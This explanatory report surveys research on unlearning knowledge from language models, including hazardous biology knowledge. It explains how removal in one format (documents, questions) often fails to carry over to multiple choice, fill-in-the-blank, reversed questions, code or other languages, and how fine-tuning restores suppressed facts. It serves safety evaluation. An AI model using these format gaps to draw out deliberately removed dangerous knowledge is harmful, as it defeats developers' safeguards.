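# Removing knowledge from language models when it is stored in one format and queried in another

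## What do "removing knowledge" and "format" mean for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which pieces of text are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train these models on text from across the internet, so the models can supply many facts, including some that a developer would rather withhold, such as a private person's address, a result from a retracted paper, or a laboratory method for making a virus more dangerous. Knowledge removal is the attempt to remove such facts and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

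Knowledge is harder to remove because the same fact can be written in many forms. A developer shows the removal method what to remove in one form, usually documents or question-answer pairs, but users can ask about it in any form. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a model that no longer answers "When was Stephen King born?" but may still pick 1947 from a list of options.

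### Weights and context

Whatever a language model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal processing units affect one another. The weights contain no separate entry for a fact that a developer could look up and delete. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which is far cheaper, by training it further on a smaller, chosen collection, for instance to improve it at one subject. Most of a model's core knowledge comes from pretraining and is hard to remove afterwards, according to *Open Technical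 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

Text in the prompt doesn't change the weights. The prompt, or context, is everything the model receives when it is used: the user's message and any documents that the user or a search tool adds. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls knowledge in the weights parametric and knowledge in the prompt contextual, and notes that models often ignore the supplied text when it conflicts with the weights.

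How well a model can use a fact can also depend on whether the fact is in its prompt or was learned through fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts in both ways. With all the statements in the prompt, the model matched descriptions of fictional celebrities to their names almost without error. After plain fine-tuning on statements that put the name before the description, it scored near zero on the same test.

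Removing knowledge means removing it from the model's weights, so a fair test keeps the answer out of the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data without text about dangerous biology and wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models did well on these questions when the abstract was in the prompt. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) had already raised this as a problem for removal as a safety measure, since users can supply the missing information in the prompt. It is less clear how much this helps users, because a model with no background in a subject may be worse at finding and using the right paper. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

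### Unlearning and data filtering

Developers may want to remove knowledge from a model for several reasons. European data-protection law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, newspapers have sued over the use of their articles, and journals retract claims that models still repeat. In AI safety, the main example is knowledge of dangerous biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support such weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

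Biology also shows how a mismatch of formats arises in ordinary practice. WMDP-Bio, a widely used public benchmark, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that stand in for hazardous ones. The accompanying text collection, intended for use in removing knowledge, has 24,453 documents, including scientific papers. A developer who uses both removes knowledge using documents but tests the removal with multiple-choice questions.

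Unlearning changes the weights of an existing model. The developer assembles a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set of material it should keep, then trains the model further to change its behavior on the first while preserving it on the second. Methods differ mainly in their loss function, the quantity that this training minimizes. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines the target by reference to a model retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. If p* denotes the probabilities that the retrained model gives to possible outputs, the unlearned model's probabilities should be as close to p* as possible. Retraining would remove the material more cleanly, but it is usually too expensive. The definition covers every possible prompt, but testers can compare models only on prompts that someone has written, which tend to be in one or two formats.

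With data filtering, the developer removes unwanted text from the training data before training a new model, so there should be nothing to unlearn. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this at Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness and dropped documents above a threshold. Filtering is attractive because it can withstand more fine-tuning than unlearning. Fine-tuning often brings unlearned knowledge back within a few hundred steps or fewer, while the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps on text about the missing topic. However, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) found that in protein models, which learn from biological data instead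 of ordinary prose, filtering was effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Bad filters are also slow to correct, because developers may not discover the problem until the end of a long training run.

### Suppression and erasure

When a model stops giving an answer, the fact may have been erased from its weights, or it may only have been suppressed, which means the fact is still in the weights but the model no longer outputs it.

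Researchers disagree about what counts as removal and what counts as suppression. Ren and colleagues classify methods by what their designers intended. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random direction, and they count it as suppression. They add that many methods designed for true removal may in practice only suppress. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a looser test, which counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, and as concealed otherwise. By that test, RMU counts as erasure, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge.

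The right definition depends on who might try to recover the knowledge. The looser test is reasonable when outsiders can only send prompts through a company's interface, but the stricter one matters when the weights are public, because anyone can then retrain the model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) makes a similar point with a scale from behavioural suppression to true forgetting, and describes true forgetting as an open challenge.

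If a model fails a question but reliably fills the same fact into a blank, the fact is still in its weights. Failure in every format tested is weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because it may only be suppressed, and another format or a little fine-tuning might bring it out. Even real erasure can be insufficient, because a model may rebuild dangerous knowledge from the harmless knowledge it keeps, as Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*.

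### Knowing a fact and using it

In this report, a model knows a fact if its weights make the right answer likely for at least one prompt that does not contain that answer. Using the fact in a task requires more than this, and models often fail to do it even when no knowledge has been removed.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and sorted their errors by whether the weights held the fact. Frontier models held nearly all the facts in the test but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, the share fell to 11–12%. So a good part of what looks like missing knowledge, even in a model from which nothing has been removed, is failed recall.

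A model may also have the knowledge a task requires but fail to apply it. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, tests the same knowledge in tasks at three levels of difficulty. For three Korean models, the share of failures due to missing knowledge fell from 41.8% at the lowest level to 14.3% at the highest, while the share due to application rose from 37.3% to 76.9%. Putting the needed knowledge in the prompt fixed most errors at the middle level, but accuracy at the highest level still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%.

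Newly taught facts follow the same pattern. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), direct recall came close to its ceiling after a few passes through the data, but accuracy was much lower on tasks that chained facts together. Under full fine-tuning, accuracy on those tasks never rose above 0.61. Failing a demanding task after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge was removed, unless the model could do the task beforehand.

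### One fact in six formats

A format is the surface form in which someone writes a fact or asks for it. One such fact could be that orvelin, an invented pigment, changes colour at a certain acidity.

| Format | The fact in that format | What the model must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in a paper | "Orvelin turned from green to blue at pH 6.2." | The text as it stands |
| Direct question | "At what pH does orvelin turn from green to blue?" | 6.2 |
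| Multiple choice | "Orvelin turns blue at pH: (A) 4.8 (B) 5.5 (C) 6.2 (D) 7.9" | C |
| Fill-in-the-blank | "Orvelin turned from green to blue at pH ___." | 6.2 |
| Reversed question | "Which pigment turns from green to blue at pH 6.2?" | Orvelin |
| Code | `colour = "blue" if ph >= 6.2 else "green"` | A working line, from a request to simulate orvelin |

Some of these differ only in wording. The blank is the paper's sentence with part of it removed, and the direct question rearranges the same words. In the reversed question, the model is given the number and must name the pigment, which is the opposite direction from the paper's sentence.

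Multiple choice and code change what the model must do with the fact. In multiple choice the correct output is a letter, so a method that has made "6.2" unlikely after "orvelin" has not made the letter C any less likely. Multiple choice also shows the model the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. The coding prompt doesn't ask for the number, so the model has to infer that the code needs it, recall it, and put it in the right place.

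Researchers test unlearning in much this way. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took claims from scientific papers and wrote eight items for each: two multiple-choice, two true-or-false, two fill-in-the-blank, and two that pair an assertion with a reason. They unlearn on some of the items and test on the rest, to see whether the model has lost the claim or only its wording. Barez and colleagues likewise say that any evaluation of unlearning should check, among other things, whether it succeeds when the knowledge is expressed in other forms.

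### Measuring how far removal carries

The format gap is the difference between how far a fact is removed in the format used for removal and how far it is removed in another. To measure it, start with the relative drop in each format:

D = (score before − score after) / score before

If the developer trained the removal on format i, the transfer from i to another format j is

T(i→j) = D(j) / D(i)

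Suppose a developer uses direct questions to remove knowledge from a model. Accuracy on direct questions falls from 80% to 20%, a relative drop of 60/80, or 75%. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank prompts falls from 80% to 60%, a relative drop of 20/80, or 25%. The format gap is the difference between these drops, 50 percentage points, and the transfer is their ratio, 25/75, or one third. A transfer of 1 means the removal carried over fully to the other format, and 0 means it did not carry over at all.

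Measured values can be lower than that. Ye and colleagues tested rejection tuning, which trains a model on question-and-answer pairs to reply that it does not know. The probability of the right answer fell by 58% on questions, 34% on blanks and 5% on multiple choice, so the transfer was about 0.59 to blanks and 0.09 to multiple choice.

The simple formula needs a correction when a model can score points by guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25, so the drop should be measured as a share of the model's margin over guessing: (before − after) / (before − 25). A fall from 80 to 60 is then a drop of 20/55, or 36%, and the transfer in the invented example becomes nearly one half. Chen and colleagues measure their filter this way. Accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is only 2.9 points but a third of the margin over guessing.

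Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, use the score of a model that never trained on the facts in question as the floor, which is better than using the score from guessing. A method that wrecks the model drives every score to the floor, which looks like high transfer, so they compare methods at the first point where about 95% of the learned advantage is gone in the language used for unlearning. Comparisons between formats need the same control, along with a check on the retain set. Small drops also make transfer unreliable, because if D(i) is only 5%, a little noise in D(j) can double the measured transfer or reduce it to zero.

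### Learning and removal can carry differently

Whether learning carries across formats is a separate question from whether removal does. Suppose a model's training data mentions orvelin only in papers. If the model could not write the code before unlearning, its failure to write it afterwards is not evidence that the method worked. If it could, learning carried over to code, and it makes sense to test whether removal does too.

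Unlearning a fact in one language may not fully remove what a model has learned of it in others. Skow and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts in one language and then unlearned the facts in that same language. The fine-tuning raised the average likelihood of the right answer by 0.82 in the training language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both question and answer were. The unlearning method RMU then removed the entire gain in the training language. It removed an average of 63.5% of the gain when both question and answer were in another language, and only 18% of those languages reached 90% removal. Languages that had gained more from fine-tuning generally lost more in unlearning, but under RMU the loss was often smaller than the gain.

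## Can a model answer questions about facts it has only read in documents?

A model can recite a document word for word and still fail simple questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with small models trained on biographies of invented people. The models could reproduce nearly every detail but answered only about one question in ten, until the training text gave the same facts in several wordings and orders. Larger models trained on the web do better, though they still answer far fewer questions from memory than with the document in the prompt.

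For knowledge removal, this makes a wrong answer weak evidence that a fact is missing from the weights.

### A hundred thousand invented people

Web-trained models are poor subjects for this kind of study because one that correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned the answer from a biography or from a quiz with the same question. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore invented 100,000 people and trained models from scratch on text about them.

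Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program drew the first five at random and set the city of work to the location of the employer's headquarters. It then wrote a six-sentence biography, one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography, the attributes always come in the same order, and the name appears only in the first sentence and is replaced by a pronoun after that.

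The main model was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. It was trained on the biographies 540 times during pretraining, after which it predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. (A token is a word or piece of a word that a model processes as one unit.) Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned it on six questions about each person in half of the group, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had been trained on the biographies of the people in the test, but not on any questions about them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

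Fine-tuning could bring accuracy close to 100% for the people whose questions were in the fine-tuning data, but average accuracy for the others was 9.7%. A model with 682 million weights that was trained on the biographies 1,350 times also failed, whatever the fine-tuning settings. Forgetting does not explain the result either, because accuracy was only slightly better with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

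Even the 9.7% average over six attributes overstates how well the model could retrieve these facts. Birth dates, at 33% accuracy, account for 5.5 of those points. For the city of work, a model could score 13.7% by always answering New York, because that share of the companies is headquartered there. There is hardly any evidence that the model could retrieve the other attributes.

Models did better on birth dates because these come right after the name. During pretraining, the model has to predict the birth date from the name alone, so it connects the two. By the time it reaches the employer, the text has also given a birth date, a city, a university and a major. Together these identify the person as well as the name does, so the model can predict the employer from them without ever connecting it with the name, which is all that a question supplies.

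### Rewording and shuffling

Allen-Zhu and Li next varied the biographies and kept the rest of the procedure the same. In some versions they reworded the text with newly drawn templates, in others they shuffled the sentences, and in others they did both.

| Biographies of each person | Average accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, in the fixed order | 41% |
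| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Every row contains the same facts and used the same amount of training, so a model with five biographies per person went through each one only about a fifth as often. Variety raised accuracy, and changing the order helped more than changing the words. Replacing pronouns with the full name also raised accuracy, and translating text into French brought it to about 40%.

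Surprisingly, shuffling the sentences once made the results worse (second row). With only one biography per person, the model still has a single fixed sequence of sentences to memorise, and the birth date no longer always follows the name.

Researchers who use this kind of data now vary the wording. A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), describes each person in newly chosen sentences every time that person appears in the training data, so that models store the attributes instead of the templates.

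### What the model has linked to the name

To find out why variety helps, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal activations with a method they call position-based probing. They froze a pretrained model, gave it a biography, and recorded the last layer's activations at six points, each just before one of the attributes. At each point they trained a linear classifier to predict all six attributes from the activations, which gave 36 tests in total. A linear classifier only computes weighted sums, so it can succeed only if the activations already contain the information in a simple form.

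The earliest point is the most informative because the model has by then processed the name and a few words such as "was born on" but none of the attributes. If the classifier can predict the employer at that point, the model has linked the employer to the name.

With one biography per person in the fixed order, accuracy on the employer stayed around 2%, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works for Meta". With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was nearly 100% for all six attributes at the earliest point.

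The cases in between fit this account. In the fixed order, the classifier could identify the birth month from the earliest point with 100% accuracy. When each person had a single biography in a random order, its accuracy fell to 26%, which helps explain the poor result in the second row of the table. The classifier predicts only the month, while answering the question requires the full date, so 100% accuracy on the month is compatible with 33% accuracy on the question.

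Allen-Zhu and Li also ran a stricter probe in which the model's input was the name alone. The probe's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions across versions of the data. If the probe's classifier could read an attribute from the name, fine-tuning could teach the model to answer questions about it.

The problem is not limited to models trained left to right. The researchers also trained a model similar to Google's BERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. It did well on birth dates and majors but badly on most other attributes. In "Bellevue, WA", for instance, the easiest clue to a hidden city is the state next to it, so the model links the city with the state and not with the person.

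Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) later studied how the link to the name forms in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained models on similar biographies and tested them on wordings that the training data had never used for the person in question. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. They then stopped improving for a while before they learned facts about individuals. This pause grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the biographies.

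Zucchet and colleagues found that the models developed the mechanism for recall during the pause. An early layer combines the parts of the name at its last token, middle layers use the result to look up what the weights store about the person, and a late layer selects the attribute needed to continue the text. Attention patterns control what information moves between tokens. To test their explanation, the researchers replaced a new model's attention patterns with those of a model that had already passed through the pause, and the new model learned without pausing.

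### Putting questions into pretraining

Adding questions to the training data can also make the facts answerable, without changing the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from scratch on all the biographies together with questions about half of the people. It correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person in the fixed order. With more natural biographies, written by Meta's Llama model, the figure was 77.7%.

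This model learned in an unusual order. It first learned to answer the questions in its training data, then memorised the biographies of the people they were about, and only later learned to use biographies to answer questions about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test. Questions made up 80% of the training text, far more than in ordinary pretraining, and a higher share gave better results.

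*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) repeated mixed training to prepare models for unlearning experiments. These models, with 20 to 210 million weights, scored about 80% on questions they had not trained on. So the effect is not limited to one laboratory's setup, although all the models tested were small and trained on very uniform text.

When the model sees the questions seems to matter because they shape how it stores the biographies. If it sees them only after pretraining, it has already linked a person's employer to the rest of the biography rather than to the person's name, and fine-tuning on questions about other people does not change that.

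### Is an unanswerable fact still in the weights?

If a biography model correctly completes a person's biography with their employer, the employer must be in its weights. The program assigned employers at random from a list of 263, so the model could not work out the answer from general knowledge. Someone who wanted to know Anya's employer could probably find out by starting her biography and letting the model continue.

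The knowledge in the weights is narrower than "Anya works for Meta" because it depends on the rest of the biography. Allen-Zhu and Li made the position-based probe more powerful by letting it adjust the body of the model slightly, but its accuracy did not rise significantly. This makes it less likely that the model had already linked the fact to the name in a way the original probe narrowly missed.

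In other cases, a little training does help a model recall the facts. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B model invented facts as pairs joined by a meaningless symbol. For example, they taught it who a person's mother was by training it on the person's name, the symbol, and the mother's name. After 20 passes, average accuracy on ordinary wordings was 36%. They then fine-tuned the model for one pass on half of the pairs, using a single normal wording for each relation, and accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to 76%.

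The fine-tuning data did not contain the answers to the remaining pairs, so those answers must have come from the weights. In a test on books and their authors, eight passes over just one pair were enough for the model to answer about 75% of questions in new wordings. All eight models that Wu and colleagues tested, with up to 14 billion weights, improved in the same way.

A likely reason fine-tuning worked here but failed on the biographies is that only the symbol separated the two names, so the model had to connect them directly, as it did with birth dates. These models had also gone through ordinary pretraining, so they already had practice answering questions.

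For real facts, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses a version of the recitation test. The researchers gave each model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and asked it to supply the next part. They chose facts that are hard to guess, and counted a fact as present if the model got it right in more than half of its gradable attempts. They then let some models reason before answering questions they had failed. With reasoning, the models answered correctly for 40–65% of the facts that had passed the recitation test, but for at most 20% of those that had not. This suggests much of the improvement came from retrieving stored facts, although reasoning could also help a model infer an answer from related knowledge.

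The inference does not work without such a test, because a model may never have learned the fact. The study included four of Google's Gemma 3 models. In the smallest, which has 1 billion weights, 85% of the facts appeared to be missing altogether, compared with 23% in the version with 27 billion.

### Real documents and larger models

Biographies made from templates are far simpler than real documents. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) took Meta's Llama 2, already pretrained on a wide range of text, and trained it further on 256 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, most of which were new to it. They then asked it questions about them.

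| Training on the film articles | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Articles, then questions about other films | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Articles and questions about other films mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Questions and articles about other films, then the test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

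Llama 2 learned a fair amount from the articles alone, unlike the models trained only on biographies. Jiang and colleagues think this is because its pretraining data included questions and answers. But even after the smaller model could predict almost every word of the articles, it answered under a third of the questions. In one article, the sentence naming the editor of *Oppenheimer* does not mention the film's title, so the model has to connect the editor with the film, much as it had to connect Anya's employer with her name.

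As in the biography experiments, questions helped more when they came early. Fine-tuning on them after the articles added only a few points, while an improved schedule that began with questions raised the smaller model's score to 48.1%. The researchers also tested the method on Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic biographies. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 29.6% of questions after training on the biographies alone, and 58.1% when it had first practiced with questions and articles on other subjects. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) later improved results on both the biographies and the film articles with a different training method. That method worked even better on paraphrased documents.

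For longer texts, simple rewording may not be enough. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) used 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. Before any further training, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 39.5% of four-option questions about them. Training on the original texts slightly lowered its score, perhaps because repeating such a narrow set of texts damaged its general abilities. Training on repeated paraphrases helped, but the benefit soon levelled off.

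Yang and colleagues got much further by having GPT-4 pick out the people, places and ideas in each text and write about how pairs and triples of them relate. Training on the resulting 455 million tokens raised accuracy to 56.2%. Retrieving passages from the original texts into the prompt, without changing the weights, gave 60.4%. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, used a related approach in which models generate their own ways of studying the documents. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 66% on a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia, compared with about 16% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents, as inferred from their figures.

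*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to this report's case, and it includes scientific papers. The researchers took 36 documents too recent to be in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, a family of open models: 12 computer science papers, 12 court opinions and 12 medical case reports. They had other models rewrite each document as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers. Then they trained OLMo 2 on different mixtures, each with the same number of tokens about the documents.

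The results depended on the format of the test. In an experiment designed to resemble normal pretraining, training on the original documents raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts only from 34.3% to 37.2%. Accuracy reached 37.5% with nine paraphrases and 42.3% with the rewritten versions alone. On fill-in-the-blank prompts, the original documents worked better than the rewritten versions alone. They improved the average log-probability of the missing words, where a number closer to zero is better, from −16.3 to −10.0, while the rewritten versions alone improved it only to −12.0. Combining paraphrases and rewritten versions gave the best result, −9.6.

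The original papers mostly taught the model to complete sentences like those in the papers, while the blogs, textbooks and questions rewritten from them improved multiple-choice performance more. Lee and colleagues found that the rewritten texts contained the target phrases less often than the originals did, so more repetition of the answers doesn't explain the advantage. The advantage was small or absent in the 1-billion-parameter model and grew with model size. Paraphrasing helped only when each training step used a fairly small batch of text, which may be why earlier studies disagreed about its value.

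### How far this holds for facts from the web

The biography models failed almost completely, but a web-trained model is unlikely to do so on well-known facts. The web gives a famous person's birthplace in many wordings and orders, and often as the answer to a question.

Varied biographies of well-known people can also help a model answer questions about lesser-known people. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original group had one biography per person, in a random order. After pretraining on both groups and fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities alone, the model answered 86.8% of questions about the original group, up from 4.4%. The varied biographies had apparently taught the model to link attributes to names, even for people with only one biography.

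This benefit was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format, for example when only one group had shuffled sentences. Replacing the celebrity biographies with text from Wikipedia and books did not help in the same way. A model may therefore be better able to answer questions about a fact from a specialised paper if its training data cover similar facts in many forms. If the paper is the only text of its kind, the fact is closer to the single-biography case. The experiments only tested questions that go from a name to an attribute. They did not test the reverse, or whether a model can write a working program based on documentation.

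Web-trained models also vary in how they store different kinds of facts. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by giving familiar categories arbitrary new labels. They fine-tuned a model to associate Paris and some other European places with "crab", and Asian places with "zebra", without mentioning continents. Then they checked whether it would associate Munich with "crab", which requires using information it already has about where Munich is.

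Across 70 such relations, the best predictor of success was how well a linear classifier could read the original category from the place's name before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. It remained at 0.70 or higher after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the names were in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. A model can recall two facts equally well but be able to build on only one of them. The experiment tests learning something new from old facts, which is harder than answering a question, but its results follow the same pattern as the biography probes.

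For ordinary questions about Wikipedia facts, wording matters little. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared questions that stayed close to the source text with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. A fact's popularity matters much more. Gemini 3 Pro passed the recitation test for 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Among the facts for which it passed, it could directly answer questions about 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

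*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that reasoning before answering closed part of this gap, raising recall by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Hazardous details from specialised papers are likely to be obscure, so a removal test that only allows immediate answers could miss many details that the model can still produce.

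## Does learning a fact in one direction make it available in the other?

Learning a fact in one direction generally does not make it available in the other. A language model trained on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" can learn to say what Hawthorne composed and still fail to name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. Several kinds of training reduce it, mostly by teaching the model the second direction too. If the weights store the two directions separately, removing one may leave the other intact.

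### Invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had GPT-4 write names and descriptions of invented people. The training sentences always put the name before the description for 30 people, and always after it for another 30. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such statements also hold in reverse. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each sentence, then asked it about the first two groups in new wordings.

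| Order in the training sentences | Question in the same direction | Question in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These results are for the largest version, with 175 billion weights. The 50% is low partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name.

A model that scores zero could still have partly learned the fact, if the correct name became more likely but not likely enough for the model to output it. The researchers therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuning runs across four model sizes.

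Varying the training settings, switching to Meta's Llama, and raising the number of documents to 40,000 did not help either. Rewording had made facts answerable in the biography experiments, but here every rewording kept the original order. When the prompt contained the statement, GPT-3 reversed it correctly 97–100% of the time, even in the smallest version. The models could therefore make the inference, but fine-tuning did not store the reversed fact in their weights.

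### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues tested real facts by asking GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of child and parent. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise as her son.

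The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training data contained. They suspect that few web pages mention the parent first. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which would lower its score at naming the child. However, the first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

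The failure also occurs in models released after 2023. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored near zero after fine-tuning, and Gemma 3 failed in 2026.

### Four ways to use a stored fact

Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same failure within days of Berglund's team. Another part of *Physics of Language Models* tests four uses of the facts in their invented biographies: retrieving an attribute, classifying it, comparing it between two people, and finding a person from their attributes. For classification and comparison, they chose models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. These models could recall the attributes almost perfectly, so any failure had to come from using the facts, not recalling them.

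Retrieval mostly worked after training on such biographies, and a model could also give two attributes in one answer. But it sometimes could not give the last part of an attribute on its own, such as the year of a birth date, even when it could recite the whole date. The order of the attributes also mattered. If every biography named the company before the city where it was based, the model answered well when it had to name the company first but badly when it had to name the city first.

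Classification and comparison were much harder. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models on questions about up to 50,000 people and tested them on questions about other people. Some questions were about birth months, and others used an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 that the researchers had assigned to each university major. The models had to answer either immediately or after writing out the attribute, for example "Communications; Music".

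| Task, after training on 50,000 people | Baseline | Immediate answer | Attribute written out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Is one person's birth month later than another's? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the remainder when the major's luckiness is divided by 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is one person's major luckier than another's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

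Even the first task took far more practice than a question about only twelve months should require. After practice on 10,000 people, only 75.9% of the model's immediate answers were correct. Practice with written-out steps did not help much when the model then had to answer without them. On the last task, it raised the accuracy of immediate answers only to 55.0%.

The written-out answers depended on ordinary recall. In the even-month task with 10,000 people, the model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it answered correctly whenever the month was right and guessed otherwise, it would score 95.5%, close to its actual 94.2%. So if unlearning removed recall of the month, it should remove most of these answers too.

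The models failed almost completely at what Allen-Zhu and Li call inverse search, which is finding a person from their attributes. They scored near zero even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Adding such questions about half of the people to the pretraining data did not help with the other half. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before the name.

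GPT-4 showed a similar weakness with well-known text. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. It could find the previous verse in the Bible, though, by writing out the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number, so it didn't have to recall the text in reverse order.

### Documents that state the fact in the opposite order

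Fine-tuning on a few invented facts might not resemble pretraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examined pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how much adding a document to the training data would change the probability of a given output.

For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the researchers searched the training data for the passages that most increased the probability of the last two words. These passages consistently gave the description before the name. In the larger models, this held even when the passages described the presidency in quite different words.

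The team then wrote test sentences about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a sentence preserved its influence as long as the name came last, but putting the name first reduced the influence considerably. Deleting the description from the reversed sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name, not from its link with the presidency.

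Translation followed the same pattern. The passages that most helped the largest model translate English into Mandarin usually had the English first. Putting the Mandarin first reduced their influence at least tenfold overall. In one example, it fell from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 of a passage with only the Mandarin text.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the model's layers explain why a fact learned in one direction may not be available in the other. A model begins processing its input in the bottom layers and forms detailed predictions of the next words in the top layers. It therefore relies on lower layers to read "George Washington" and on upper layers to predict it. These layers have separate weights, so changing what one set represents about Washington does not directly change the other.

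This is a hypothesis about the cause, and the measurements also have limits. Influence functions approximate the effect of small changes to a finished model, so they could miss learning that involves several parts of the model changing together. This is less of a concern given the fine-tuning results, where researchers trained the models and still found no transfer to the reverse direction.

### Which words the model learns to predict

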